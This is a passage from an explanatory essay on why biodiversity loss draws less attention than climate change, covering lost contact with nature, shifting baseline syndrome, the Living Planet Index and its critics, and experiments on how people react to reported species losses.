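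Some researchers also question whether "extinction" is the right word. Susan Clayton and others prefer "transformation of experience" in an essay that NAAEE summarised for environmental educators in *New ways of considering nature and human experiences of nature*. If people now meet different species in different ways, a fall in one kind of contact may come with a rise in another, as it did for the skylarks and hedgehogs. Contact with wild plants and animals has probably fallen in Japan, and some outdoor activities have declined in the United States, but nobody has measured such contact in most of the world.

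### Does contact make the threat feel closer?

A fall in contact with nature would matter for the attention gap only if people with less contact notice less of what is happening to nature. *The Greater the Contact, the Closer the Threat* comes closest to testing this. It reports two surveys on the "psychological distance" of biodiversity loss. Judging by the published statistics, they had roughly 260 and 180 participants. A threat is psychologically distant if people think it is happening far away, lies in the future, affects people unlike themselves or may not be happening at all.

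In both surveys, people who took more walks in nature saw biodiversity loss as less distant on all four measures. The association was weak in the first survey, where someone one standard deviation above average in walking scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations lower on distance. It was stronger in the second, where the difference was 0.31 to 0.38. Walking, age, gender and living or growing up near nature together explained only 4 to 12 per cent of the variation in how distant biodiversity loss felt.

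Living close to nature made no detectable difference in either survey. In the first, people who had grown up close to nature placed the loss slightly further away in time, but this did not recur in the second. These findings make it harder to argue that contact itself makes the loss seem closer. People who already worry about birds may go for more walks to see them, but where people live depends more on rents and jobs. If contact alone made the threat seem closer, people who lived beside woods should have felt some of the effect. It may have been too small for these samples to detect, since many people who live near a wood never go in.

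In the second survey, walkers were also more likely to avoid disposable products, limit their water use and buy organic or regional food. When the researchers took psychological distance into account, the association between walking and avoiding disposables fell from 0.32 to 0.21, and the association with limiting water use disappeared. Walks may have made the threat feel closer and so led people to change their habits, but the results fit equally well with some people caring more about the environment and therefore walking more, worrying more and buying organic or regional food.

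In the first survey, only 6.9 per cent of the words that people associated with biodiversity concerned risk or loss, such as "extinction", while 31.7 per cent were general words like "nature" and "life". Much as in the German word test, "biodiversity" on its own mostly made people think of living things and seldom of their disappearance.

Most other evidence has the same weakness. Researchers typically ask adults about their present attitudes and what they did as children. In one survey of more than 1,000 Americans, those who remembered playing in the woods or planting seeds had more pro-environmental attitudes. This may be partly because committed environmentalists have more reason to remember those experiences. The examples in Soga and Gaston's 2026 review are also mainly associations. In Japan, for instance, schoolteachers who had more contact with nature as children talk more about wild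 plants in class.

Research on summer camps avoids some of these problems because the children's surroundings change over a few days and nobody has to remember their childhood. Soga and Gaston report that even a few days outdoors can have lasting effects on children's affection for nature, their ecological knowledge and their willingness to act. But camps are intense and organised, with adults who explain what the children are looking at, so everyday contact with nature may not have the same effects.

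In *Psychological and physical connections with nature*, a review of many pooled analyses, Barragan-Jason, Loreau and colleagues (2022) conclude that connections with nature improve both well-being and conservation. Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show whether contact or attitudes came first if the original surveys measured both at the same time.

Most of this work is about whether people like nature and want to protect it, and much less is about whether they notice that species are disappearing. One exception is a study in south-west China, which found that knowledge of woodland birds faded after they had died out locally, particularly among younger people who had never seen or heard them, and people who don't know a bird existed can't notice its loss. Soga and Gaston also suggest that detachment from nature may make biodiversity loss less salient to business leaders,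 but the evidence on such leaders is limited.

Contact can even hide a decline. About 12.6 million British households (48 per cent) put out food for birds, according to *Human–nature interactions and the consequences and drivers of provisioning wildlife* (Cox and Gaston, 2018). Feeding raises the number of birds in gardens, including some species in steep decline across the wider region. A family that sees many birds at its feeder has good reason to think that birds are doing well.

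### Concern in cities

Losing contact with nature does not seem to make people stop caring about it. Europe is one of the most urban parts of the world, yet the Eurobarometer found widespread concern for nature there. *The Greater the Contact, the Closer the Threat* also found that people who lived far from nature felt no more distant from the threat than those who lived near it.

One reply is that where people live is a poor measure of their contact with nature. Many rural people in India live far from any land with low human impact. Modern farmers may spend the day in a soundproof, air-conditioned cab while sensors monitor the crops, and a city clerk may watch birds every weekend. Where people grew up may also matter more than where they live now. In a British survey, people who grew up in the countryside had a stronger emotional connection with nature than people who grew up in towns.

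Another reply is that lost contact lowers salience rather than concern. Someone who never sees a swallow may sincerely tell a pollster that swallows matter, then fail to notice a spring when none arrive. This is plausible, and it fits the European surveys better than the claim that people have stopped caring. But it changes the theory, because Pyle, Soga and Gaston expected lost contact to reduce concern. Most of the research has looked for that effect, and there is hardly any direct evidence that lost contact mainly keeps species out of mind.

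### Weather and wildlife

Losing everyday contact with nature probably hides species decline more than it hides warming, because almost everyone still experiences the weather. A person who has never left the city centre can tell a hot summer from a cool one, and forecasts give the temperature every day. But to notice that a species has gone, a person has to know that it used to be there and be able to tell it from similar ones.

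Cox and Gaston write that most people can't judge how many species are around them and respond instead to how many there seem to be. People who know little about wildlife may also fail to notice the animals they encounter. Both children and adults increasingly find introduced species easier to recognise than native ones. A park could lose ten native bird species and gain a few noisy parrots, and many visitors would think it had as much wildlife as before.

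Climate change is also hard to notice directly, so the difference from species decline is smaller than it first appears. Nobody can feel a rise of one degree spread over several decades, and a hot afternoon is evidence of warming only when combined with long records. People rely on scientists to detect both trends. But once scientists have announced a warming trend, people can connect it with weather they already notice. Most people have no comparable experience of beetles or freshwater mussels.

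Lost contact with nature also doesn't fit the timing of the gap in coverage well. Pyle dates the move away from the countryside to the years after the Second World War, and he was writing about vanishing neighbourhood wildlife in 1978. There is no sign that contact collapsed around 2000, when climate coverage overtook biodiversity coverage. Editors may have had little reason to expand biodiversity coverage for a public that couldn't recognise the species around it, but something else must have made them write so much more about the climate.

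## Why does each generation accept a poorer nature as normal?

Fishers work among wild animals, so lost contact with nature can't explain any decline they overlook. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly proposed another explanation, which he called "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its careers as the baseline and judges later changes against them. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have fallen, and the lower level becomes the new baseline. According to *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis by Jones (2021), Pauly expected this to produce poor reference points and a gradual acceptance of losses.

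In the same year, Kahn and Friedman described something similar in inner-city children, who tolerated more environmental damage than the researchers had expected. The idea has since spread from fisheries to wildlife in general, and many conservationists now treat it as a main reason the public accepts the loss of species.

### Three generations on one island

Suppose an island had 1,000 pairs of lapwings sixty years ago and has lost 2 per cent of its remaining pairs every year since. It now has 298 pairs. Three women from one family each compare that figure with the number of pairs when they were 18.

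| | Turned 18 | Pairs at the time | Loss since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother, 78 | 60 years ago | 1,000 | 70% |
| Mother, 53 | 35 years ago | 603 | 51% |
| Daughter, 28 | 10 years ago | 364 | 18% |

All three are right about their own adult lives. The daughter is mistaken only if she assumes 364 pairs is normal for the island. She might then consider a return to 364 a full recovery, although her grandmother knew almost three times as many.

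Even the grandmother may underestimate the loss. If the decline began forty years before she turned 18, the island once had about 2,240 pairs and has lost 87 per cent of them. The yearly loss also gets smaller as the population shrinks. The island lost 20 pairs in the grandmother's first year as an adult and now loses about six a year, so the daughter has less to notice.

### Generational and personal amnesia

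The daughter's mistake is an example of generational amnesia, in which younger people don't know about an earlier state because they never saw it and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people forget a change they lived through, as the grandmother would if she had seen 1,000 pairs but now believed there had always been about 300. Jones suggests several possible causes, including a general tendency to remember the past as similar to the present. The difference matters because a grandmother with a good memory can correct her granddaughter, but one with personal amnesia will confirm the mistake.

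Papworth and colleagues (2009) set conditions that a study must meet to claim it has found generational or personal amnesia. As Jones explains them, the wildlife must really have changed, and researchers must compare people's perceptions with biological data. For generational amnesia, people of all ages must describe the present accurately, while their accounts of past change differ with age or experience. For personal amnesia, people must, regardless of age, describe the present accurately but wrongly believe the past was the same.

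These conditions rule out some simpler explanations. Without biological data, researchers can't tell whether older people are remembering a golden age that never existed, an error that psychologists call a memory illusion. And if younger people are wrong about today's birds as well as past ones, they may just know less about birds.

### What fishers remember

Most of the early evidence came from fishing communities. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

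These differences don't prove that anyone has forgotten anything, because the older fishers and the grandmother on the island have had more time to see species decline. A better sign of amnesia is that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, even though people who had caught them were still alive.

In a second survey from the same region, *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, older fishers also reported a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones. Jones doesn't accept either survey as confirmation, because both assume that people's perceptions follow directly from their age.

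Fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, showed how a decline can come to look natural. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 per cent of the older fishers who used beach seines, nets hauled in from the shore, recognised one species of shark as overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The fishers had also switched to species that their predecessors ignored or used only as bait, so a newcomer who sees nets full of these fish has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

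### Tests with bird counts

Birds allow a stricter test because volunteers have counted them for decades. Papworth and colleagues looked for shifting baselines in three case studies. Two concerned people who hunted wild animals for meat, and neither had enough biological data to confirm the syndrome. The third compared the memories of villagers in Yorkshire, England, with bird censuses. Older villagers were more aware of how bird numbers had changed over the previous 20 years, and older, more experienced villagers were better at naming the birds that used to be most common. Some villagers also showed signs of personal amnesia. Those who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's most common birds when asked about the past.

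The researchers treated the older villagers' memories with some caution. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge*, one of them warned that time can distort individual and collective memories and that nothing can replace long-term monitoring.

In a later and larger British study, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020), Jones, Turvey and colleagues questioned 330 people online about ten bird species and compared their answers with long-term population data. The species included the goldfinch, blue tit and house sparrow, and the data came from the British Trust for Ornithology, according to *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia* (2020). Older people's accounts of the past matched the data better than younger people's. This is fairly strong evidence because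 participants had to describe conditions when they were 18, which was more than fifty years earlier for a 70-year-old but only seven for a 25-year-old. Forgetting should therefore have made the older people less accurate. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a few participants also showed personal amnesia, meaning that they knew well which birds were common now but remembered no change.

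Older people may have done better partly because they knew more about birds. When Jones later combined British and Finnish answers, people who recognised more species or had watched birds for longer tended to judge abundance more accurately. Age and knowledge are hard to separate in such surveys, since people learn about birds as they get older.

Jones and colleagues also asked people how much three declining species, the house sparrow, the cuckoo and the tree pipit, needed conservation. They report that older people saw a greater need for it, but Anthropocene Magazine describes a link between age, awareness of the decline and support for conservation only for the sparrow and the pipit. Either way, this is some of the only direct evidence that shifting baselines affect what people want done about wildlife. The opinions were all given at one time, so older people may support conservation for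 other reasons too.

The pattern also appears in Bolivia. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues (2015) interviewed 300 adults in 13 villages there about deforestation and species loss, and older people recognised more long-term change than younger hunters did. Jones considers this one of the few studies to have taken the steps Papworth's conditions require.

### Professionals and their targets

Pauly was writing about scientists and managers, but there is less evidence of the syndrome among them than among the public. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who managed or monitored birds in England. When asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six species, more experienced people did not give significantly different answers from less experienced ones. A sample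 of 44 could easily miss a modest effect, but the researchers calculated that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too small to matter in practice. Managers may be less prone to the syndrome because they can look up old counts instead of relying on memory.

The usual counterexample is the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 British officials set restoration goals for it using data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast changes since the early nineteenth century, according to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*. The goals ignored about two centuries of losses. But Jones points out that the historical baseline came from old witness accounts, which researchers could not compare directly with modern data. An official may also know about the earlier losses and still choose recent figures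 because they are more reliable or make the goal easier to meet. An unambitious target is therefore weak evidence that anyone has forgotten the past.

Baselines can also rise. Jones describes a moor in rural Scotland where local people passionately opposed restoring woodland. One generation later, residents stopped the same trees from being harvested. People seem to become attached to the landscape they know, whether it is richer or poorer than before. This attachment makes restoration hard to start but may help protect it later.

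### When a species drops out of memory

A species can decline while people still know it. In "societal extinction", a species fades from a community's collective memory, which may happen before or after the species itself dies out.

The Yangtze river dolphin, or baiji, is a well-documented case. Fishing gear accidentally killed many of the dolphins, and their habitat deteriorated. When Turvey and colleagues (2010) showed photographs of the animal to people in Chinese fishing communities, younger people, especially those under 49, were significantly less likely to recognise it. The baiji was large and distinctive, and Jones describes the communities as having strong ties between generations, yet many younger people had not learned about it from their elders. A similar loss of knowledge occurred with the woodland birds of south-west China.

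Losing such knowledge can make a decline harder to study as well as harder to notice. *Oral history as a citizen science tool to understand biodiversity loss* describes interviews with three generations in Morelia, Mexico, about the disappearance of the city's fireflies. The researchers wanted to reconstruct the fireflies' history and find out whether people's baselines had shifted, but these aims conflict if memory is the only evidence. When an older resident remembers many fireflies and a younger one remembers few, researchers need other records to tell whether the younger person has forgotten or the older one is exaggerating.

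Societal extinction can only affect species that people once knew. The Catarina pupfish, a tiny fish from a very small area of Mexico, went extinct in 2014. *The epistemological implications of species extinction* lists it among recent losses that caused little public concern because the species were obscure. Most people outside its range could not have forgotten the pupfish, because they had never heard of it. The same is true of the millions of species that biologists have yet to name. Forgetting may help explain why people overlook the decline of sparrows, sharks and river dolphins, but those are a very small part of biodiversity.

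### Do people forget the old climate too?

Shifting baselines explain the attention gap only if they hide species decline more than warming, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages saw their environment. Of the 77 measures in those studies, 64 pointed clearly in one direction or the other, and in 55 of these, older people had the higher baseline or perceived more damage.

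More than half of the measures concerned climate, such as changes in temperature, rainfall or drought. Older people had the higher baseline in 24 of the 31 climate measures with a clear result. For natural resources, mainly fish, they did in 22 of 23. Only five measures came from studies of biodiversity loss itself. Older people had the higher baseline in three of these, and the other two were unclear.

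Shifting baselines therefore seem to affect perceptions of climate as well as wildlife. Soga and Gaston offer explanations for the higher share for fish that don't depend on people forgetting animals more easily than weather. Fish stocks have fallen a lot, so older fishers have more change to report. Farmers whose crops depend on rain have good reason to watch the weather closely. Fisheries researchers who found no age difference may also have left their results unpublished.

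The review can't settle how the two problems compare among newspaper readers in rich countries. Only one of its 42 climate measures came from a high-income country, and 39 came from farmers, fishers and others who make their living from natural resources. If Kenyan farmers have forgotten how reliable the rains used to be, that is poor evidence that Londoners have forgotten cold winters. The gap in newspaper coverage, however, was measured in the United States, Canada and Britain.

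Some of the age differences may also not reflect forgetting. Many of the studies asked people how much conditions had changed, and older people have lived through more change. The lapwing family would give three different answers even if they all had perfect memories. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that this kind of question is a less direct test. Their review also counted only the direction of each result, so a tiny difference in a small sample counted as much as a large difference in a big one.

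None of the studies followed people over time, so the differences between generations may come from how each one grew up and not from a baseline that keeps falling. Older people may also exaggerate past conditions. Soga and Gaston think this had little effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment had deteriorated. That makes it unlikely that older people imagined the decline, but they could still have overstated it.

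### Thermometers and species counts

The clearest remaining difference between the two problems is that climate change has better records to correct people's memories. Weather stations have measured temperature since the nineteenth century, so a forecaster can tell viewers that a month was the warmest on record even if none of them remember the earlier ones. The daughter on the island could learn from the evening news that the past was cooler, but she could learn about the missing lapwings only if someone had counted them before she was born.

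*How should we bend the curve of biodiversity loss* points out that many measures of biodiversity start in the 1970s, when much extinction had already happened, especially in temperate regions and on oceanic islands. It compares such places to a repeatedly burgled house, where each burglary takes less because less is left. A place that lost its most vulnerable species long ago may now show little further decline and look healthy. Anyone who uses a record that begins in the 1970s as a baseline can therefore mistake an already reduced population for a normal one.

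Longer records are hard to put together. Jones cites a review of insect declines by Didham and colleagues (2020), which explains that animal numbers vary greatly from year to year. Researchers therefore need many years of counts to distinguish a trend from ordinary variation, and they can mistake an unusually good or bad starting year for the normal state. Archaeological remains, old fishing accounts or photographs can extend some records further back. Two photographs in Jones's thesis show the trophy fish caught by the same Florida boat in 1957 and 2007, displayed on the same board. Such sources can show that a place has changed, but rarely by exactly how much.

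Temperature also varies from year to year, but thermometers can measure it the same way in London, Nairobi or Lima. A count of lapwings in London can't be used to estimate the number of beetles there, let alone the number of frogs in Peru.

Because of these gaps in the records, shifting baselines explain the neglect of species better than the survey evidence alone would suggest. People probably adjust to both climate change and species loss, but public records correct their view of the climate much more often. Britain has decades of bird counts, yet many people in the 2020 survey misjudged how common birds had been, so a record does not by itself correct people's memories. Someone also has to tell the public what the record shows, often enough and simply enough for people to remember it.

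## Does the lack of a single number keep biodiversity loss out of view?

Climate change can be summarized by how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century and the 1.5°C rise that governments have agreed to try not to exceed. Legagneux and colleagues suggest that newspapers write less about biodiversity partly because it has no equally clear benchmark that governments can turn into policy. Biodiversity does have one famous number, the Living Planet Index, but journalists often misreport it and ecologists disagree about how much to trust it.

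### Why gases add up and species don't

Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they trap heat and how long they stay in the air, but they all warm the planet. Scientists can therefore convert them into a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over a century, a tonne of methane traps roughly 30 times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years the figure is about 80, because methane breaks down fairly quickly. Once scientists agree on a period, they can add up the emissions of every farm, car and power station. They can also translate carbon dioxide into temperature, since each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly half a degree, wherever it is emitted.

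Nobody can convert a beetle species, a thousand lapwings and a healthy peat bog into one unit in this way. They are different kinds of thing, and one measure can hold steady or rise while another falls. If a dozen species of wild bee die out and a farmer brings in honeybee hives, the hives may pollinate the crops just as well. A timber plantation may store a lot of carbon and support very few birds.

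Even a plain count of species can mislead, because the result depends on the size of the area counted. Suppose four islands each have 12 species of land bird that live nowhere else, 48 in all. Settlers arrive with cats, and each island loses four of its species. The settlers also introduce the same four kinds of songbird to every island. Each island still has 12 species, so the average local count has not changed, but 16 species have gone extinct. If the settlers had introduced five kinds of songbird, every local count would have risen.

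Any single number for biodiversity must leave most of it out. The Living Planet Index, for example, measures only how the abundance of vertebrates has changed, so it leaves out plants, fungi and invertebrates.

### How the Living Planet Index works

The Zoological Society of London (ZSL) calculates the index, and the conservation organisation WWF publishes it every two years in its Living Planet Report. The 2026 edition covers 35,803 populations of 5,790 species and gives an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, according to ZSL's *Living Planet Index*. A "population" here means the animals of one species that researchers have monitored in one place, so the elephants of Tanzania and South Africa count separately.

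For each population, ZSL divides each year's number by the previous year's, so a fall from 200 to 150 gives 0.75. It averages these ratios within each species, then across larger groups such as birds, and then across regions, giving more weight to groups and regions with more species. The index starts at 1 in 1970, and ZSL multiplies it by the average ratio for each following year. By 2022 it had reached 0.27, an average fall of about 2.5 per cent a year.

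The average is a geometric mean. Leaving aside the weights and the gaps in the data, the index for *n* populations over the whole period is

(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

where each *r* is a population's final size divided by its starting size. If one population doubles and another halves, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, their geometric mean is 1, and the index stays where it was. An ordinary average of +100 per cent and −50 per cent would show a 25 per cent increase. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, criticise much about the index but defend this choice, because populations grow and shrink by multiplication.

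The index can fall steeply while the number of animals hardly changes. Here is an invented stretch of coast with three species of bird:

| | 1970 | 2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulls | 10,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 |
| Terns | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Plovers | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| All birds | 10,200 | 10,120 | 0.99 |

The geometric mean of the three ratios is the cube root of 0.0101, or about 0.22, so the index has fallen by 78 per cent, while the coast has lost less than 1 per cent of its birds. The index is useful because it reflects the near disappearance of two species, which would be hard to see in a total that included the gulls.

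The index can also understate the number of animals lost. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) gives the example of two black rhino populations. Between 1980 and 2017, poaching reduced Tanzania's rhinos from 3,795 to 160, while Botswana's increased from 30 to 50. The two countries together lost 95 per cent of their rhinos, but the geometric mean shows a 74 per cent decline. Without the original counts, nobody can tell from the index how many animals were lost.

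### What 73 per cent does not mean

Many headlines wrongly treat the index as a count of lost animals. Our World in Data lists several, including one from the World Economic Forum that "we've lost 60% of wildlife" and one from The Guardian that humanity had "wiped out 60% of animal populations". The index does not give the share of animals, populations or species that have disappeared, or even the share in decline. In the 2024 edition, 50 per cent of the populations were declining, 43 per cent were increasing and 7 per cent were stable, according to Our World in Data's *The 2024 Living Planet Index reports a 73% average decline* (2024). The average still fell steeply because the declines tend to be much larger than the increases.

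Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) explains that the world does not have 73 per cent fewer wild animals, and Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) adds that the figure is especially sensitive to changes in populations that are already small. But anyone who reads only those two headlines could easily conclude that the number of wild animals has fallen by 73 per cent.

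The figure is also a poor guide to recent change. It was 69 per cent in the 2022 edition and 73 per cent in both 2024 and 2026. Most of the increase came from new data, including 45 per cent more African populations, and from a decision to leave out non-native species, so the figures don't show that wildlife declined quickly for two years and then stopped. Those changes moved the whole curve, including its earlier years. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, advise against comparing one edition with another for this reason. An editor therefore can't use two Living Planet Reports to say how much wildlife declined between them, in the way that they can report that this year was warmer than last year.

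### Is the decline real?

Because the index multiplies ratios, one collapse can outweigh many stable populations. If nine populations stay the same and a tenth falls by 99 per cent, the index drops by 37 per cent. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues, including Robin Freeman, who works on the index at ZSL, argued that something like this was happening worldwide. According to Toszogyova and colleagues, removing the populations with the steepest declines, fewer than 3 per cent of the total, turned the overall fall into a rise. On this view, a few groups of animals are in severe trouble, and conservationists should concentrate on them instead of assuming that all wildlife is collapsing.

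Removing only the worst cases is bound to raise an average, so ZSL also recalculates the index without the extremes at both ends. Our World in Data reports that, for the 2026 edition, leaving out the most extreme 2.5 or 5 per cent of populations changed the result by only a few percentage points. Leaving out 10 per cent reduced the decline from 73 to 64 per cent. A few extreme declines therefore can't account for the whole headline figure. Leung and colleagues still have a point, because with about half the populations stable or growing, "wildlife is down 73 per cent" describes most places badly.

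Toszogyova and colleagues make the more serious charge that the calculation exaggerates the decline. Suppose a population always has three animals, but surveyors sometimes miscount. One pair of surveys finds three and then five, while another finds three and then one. The errors are the same size, but the ratios are 5/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.75. The index would therefore show a decline of about 25 per cent in a population that never changed. ZSL smooths out such errors only in series of more than five counts. When Toszogyova and colleagues removed the series with only two counts, the decline became 14.3 per cent smaller.

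Early records can also have too much influence, because the index carries each year's change forward to all later years. Between 1974 and 1977, a single shrinking population of adders, counted four times, represented all the reptiles and amphibians in a region that includes Europe and northern Asia. That region's index ended 17 per cent below its starting level with the adders included, but 72 per cent above it without them. The adders' effect on the index for all land animals was only 3.3 per cent, and ZSL has since excluded them, but Toszogyova and colleagues found other groups that still depend on a single population.

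The weights matter even more. The tropics have more species than Europe and North America but are underrepresented in the data, so ZSL gives tropical populations more weight to compensate. *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index* (McRae, Deinet and Freeman, 2017) reports a decline of 58 per cent between 1970 and 2012 with the weights and 20 per cent without them. The weighted figure is a better estimate for vertebrates as a whole if the tropical populations in the index are typical of the tropics. If researchers there have mainly studied declining populations, the weights increase the resulting error.

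ZSL's main defence is that stricter rules would discard the data it most needs. Deinet and colleagues report that requiring at least three, five or ten counts per population would have removed 21, 39 or 59 per cent of the 2024 data. Excluding series with only two counts would remove a study that found steep declines in 42 African birds of prey. In *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*, McRae, Marconi and colleagues likewise reply that each choice about sparse data affects which animals and regions the index represents. In their *Reply to* the ZSL team, Storch, Smyčka and Toszogyova say that reviewers had already discussed many of the team's points before the original paper came out.

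These are good reasons to keep the sparse data, but they do not show that the resulting figure is unbiased. In the 2026 tests, leaving out populations with less than ten years of data reduced the estimated decline from 73 to about 40 per cent. Our World in Data attributes this to the length of the monitoring. The number of counts is a more likely cause, because Deinet and colleagues found in 2024 that the length of a series made little difference, while the number of counts made a large one.

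A 40 per cent average decline in half a century would still be alarming, and Toszogyova and colleagues warn against concluding that vertebrates are doing well. But whether the figure is 40 or 73 per cent depends on technical decisions that most readers will never hear about. The global temperature record also has sparse early data and statistical adjustments, but several research groups have calculated it separately and found nearly the same amount of warming.

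### Twenty extinctions a year

A count of extinctions would be easier to understand than an average of ratios. In 2020 Mark Rounsevell and colleagues proposed in the journal *Science* that governments aim to keep extinctions well below 20 a year over the next century, among all the species scientists have described. They wanted a biodiversity equivalent of the temperature limit for climate change.

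About two million species have been described, so 20 extinctions a year is a rate of 10 per million species-years. Birds and mammals have been going extinct at about three times that rate since 1500. If all described species were disappearing as fast, the world would be losing 60 a year, and governments would have to cut that number by at least two-thirds to bring it down to 20 or fewer.

But the Red List records only 951 extinctions in roughly five centuries, or fewer than two a year, and governments could cite that count to claim they had already met the target. To show that they had not, scientists would need to estimate unrecorded extinctions, and opponents could dispute those estimates just as critics disputed the figure of a million threatened species. Confirming an extinction can also take decades, so a government could miss the target long before anyone knew.

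Such a target would also leave out most of the damage that happens before a species dies out. Tanzania could lose 96 per cent of its rhinos without adding to the total.

A limit on extinctions is a much worse summary of biodiversity loss than a temperature limit is of climate change. Global temperature leaves out a lot too, such as rainfall and sea level, but warming causes many of the harms that people care about, such as melting ice and worse heatwaves, so a limit on temperature also limits them. Extinction comes at the end, after a species has become rare and its ecosystem has already changed. Abundance gives an earlier warning, which is one reason *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool* gives for measuring it.

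### What governments chose instead

In December 2022 governments agreed the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the current plan under the UN biodiversity treaty. It has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. Under Goal A alone, countries are to stop human-caused extinctions of known threatened species, cut the rate and risk of extinction tenfold, restore the abundance of native wild species, and protect ecosystems and genetic diversity.

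The framework measures progress with several sets of indicators. The main set, the headline indicators, includes four for Goal A: the extent of natural ecosystems, the risk of ecosystem collapse, the risk of species extinction, and the share of populations large enough to keep their genetic diversity. The Living Planet Index was a headline indicator under the previous plan but now ranks lower. Deinet and colleagues list it as a component or complementary indicator for two goals and four targets.

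This is a sensible way to monitor nature because a country can't use an increase in its forests to hide the loss of its frogs. It is much less useful to a journalist with room for one figure. The best-known number in the framework is probably the target of protecting 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, or "30 by 30". That figure is easy to repeat, but it measures what governments do. A country could protect 30 per cent of its land and still lose species, for example if it chose ice and desert where few of them live.

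### Do larger losses feel worse?

Campaigners who want a better number usually assume that a large loss will upset people more than a small one. *Affective reactions to losses and gains in biodiversity* (White, Bratman and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that tested this. In the first, 393 people in the United States read about the birds at a site in Texas. In the second, 570 people in Britain read about the fish in an invented bay. Each participant read one report, which compared surveys from 1996 and 2016 and showed that the site had gained or lost 5, 10, 15 or 20 species from a starting number of 24 or 44.

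Participants then rated how strongly they felt emotions such as happiness, anger and sadness. The researchers subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones, which gave a score between −6 and +6. These were the average scores for losses:

| Species lost | Birds (US) | Fish (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.28 | −1.77 |
| 10 | −2.76 | −2.44 |
| 15 | −2.67 | −2.60 |
| 20 | −2.63 | −2.82 |

Among the Americans, the size of the loss made no significant difference. Those who read that a site had gone from 24 bird species to four gave an average score of −2.74, while those who read that it had gone from 24 to 19 gave −2.35. The British participants reacted more strongly to larger losses of fish, but a loss four times as large made the reaction only about 60 per cent stronger. Psychologists call this weak response to size scope insensitivity. Economists have found a similar pattern when they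 ask people how much they would pay to protect wildlife.

The direction of change mattered far more. People felt good about a site if its number of bird species had risen from 24 (an average rating of 3.38) and bad if it had fallen from 44 (−2.69). Whether the final number, in 2016, was 29, 34 or 39 made no detectable difference. Most people don't know how many bird species a Texan wetland should have, so they relied on the comparison in the report.

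Gains also produced stronger feelings than losses of the same size, contrary to what the researchers expected. This may be because good news about wildlife is more surprising or gives people hope. The result is less certain for birds, because it disappeared when White and colleagues put back the participants they had excluded for careless or mistaken answers. WWF's 2026 report, subtitled "The Science of Hope", presents its 73 per cent figure alongside recoveries, such as the rise in wild tigers from about 3,200 in 2010 to about 5,700 in 2025.

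About one participant in five (88 of the 497 Americans and 179 of the 817 British participants) could not correctly say whether the number of species had risen or fallen after reading a short report they had agreed to read, even though its headline sentence gave the answer. Their answers were excluded. Some may have been confused because a few groups of species moved against the overall trend, and others were probably not paying attention.

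White and colleagues measured how participants felt immediately after reading a report, but did not test whether they would remember it, look for more news or donate money. Neither sample was nationally representative. Participants saw one figure at a time, as newspaper readers normally do. Someone who saw two reports side by side would probably react more strongly to the loss of 20 species than to the loss of five.

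If these results hold for real news, the dispute over whether the index should show 40 or 73 per cent has little effect on public alarm, though it matters a lot to science. The common misreading of the index may also alarm people less than ecologists fear, since readers might feel much the same about an average decline of 73 per cent as about the loss of 73 per cent of all animals. White and colleagues themselves describe the 2018 index as showing that "biodiversity levels have dropped by 60%", which is not what it measured.

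There is no obvious reason why scope insensitivity should affect concern about species more than concern about the climate. Someone who reads about 3°C of warming may feel no worse than someone who reads about 2°C. Scope insensitivity can help explain why large numbers cause little alarm, but it can't by itself explain why climate change gets more attention than biodiversity loss.

### Would a better number bring more attention?

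The dates don't fit the idea that a headline number put climate change ahead. Newspaper coverage of the two subjects began to diverge around 2000. Biodiversity already had a headline number by then, because WWF had published the first Living Planet Index in 1998. Governments did not write the 2°C limit into a UN climate agreement until 2010, and they added 1.5°C in 2015. Global temperature records go back much further, but they already existed in the 1990s, when the two subjects got about the same coverage.

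The newspaper count is an imperfect test of this because its search terms could have missed stories about the index. The temperature limits may also have drawn more coverage to climate change later on. The gap in coverage was widest on record in 2016, the year after governments agreed on 1.5°C in Paris. But the Paris summit was major news, and governments may have agreed on a limit partly because the public was already paying attention to the climate.

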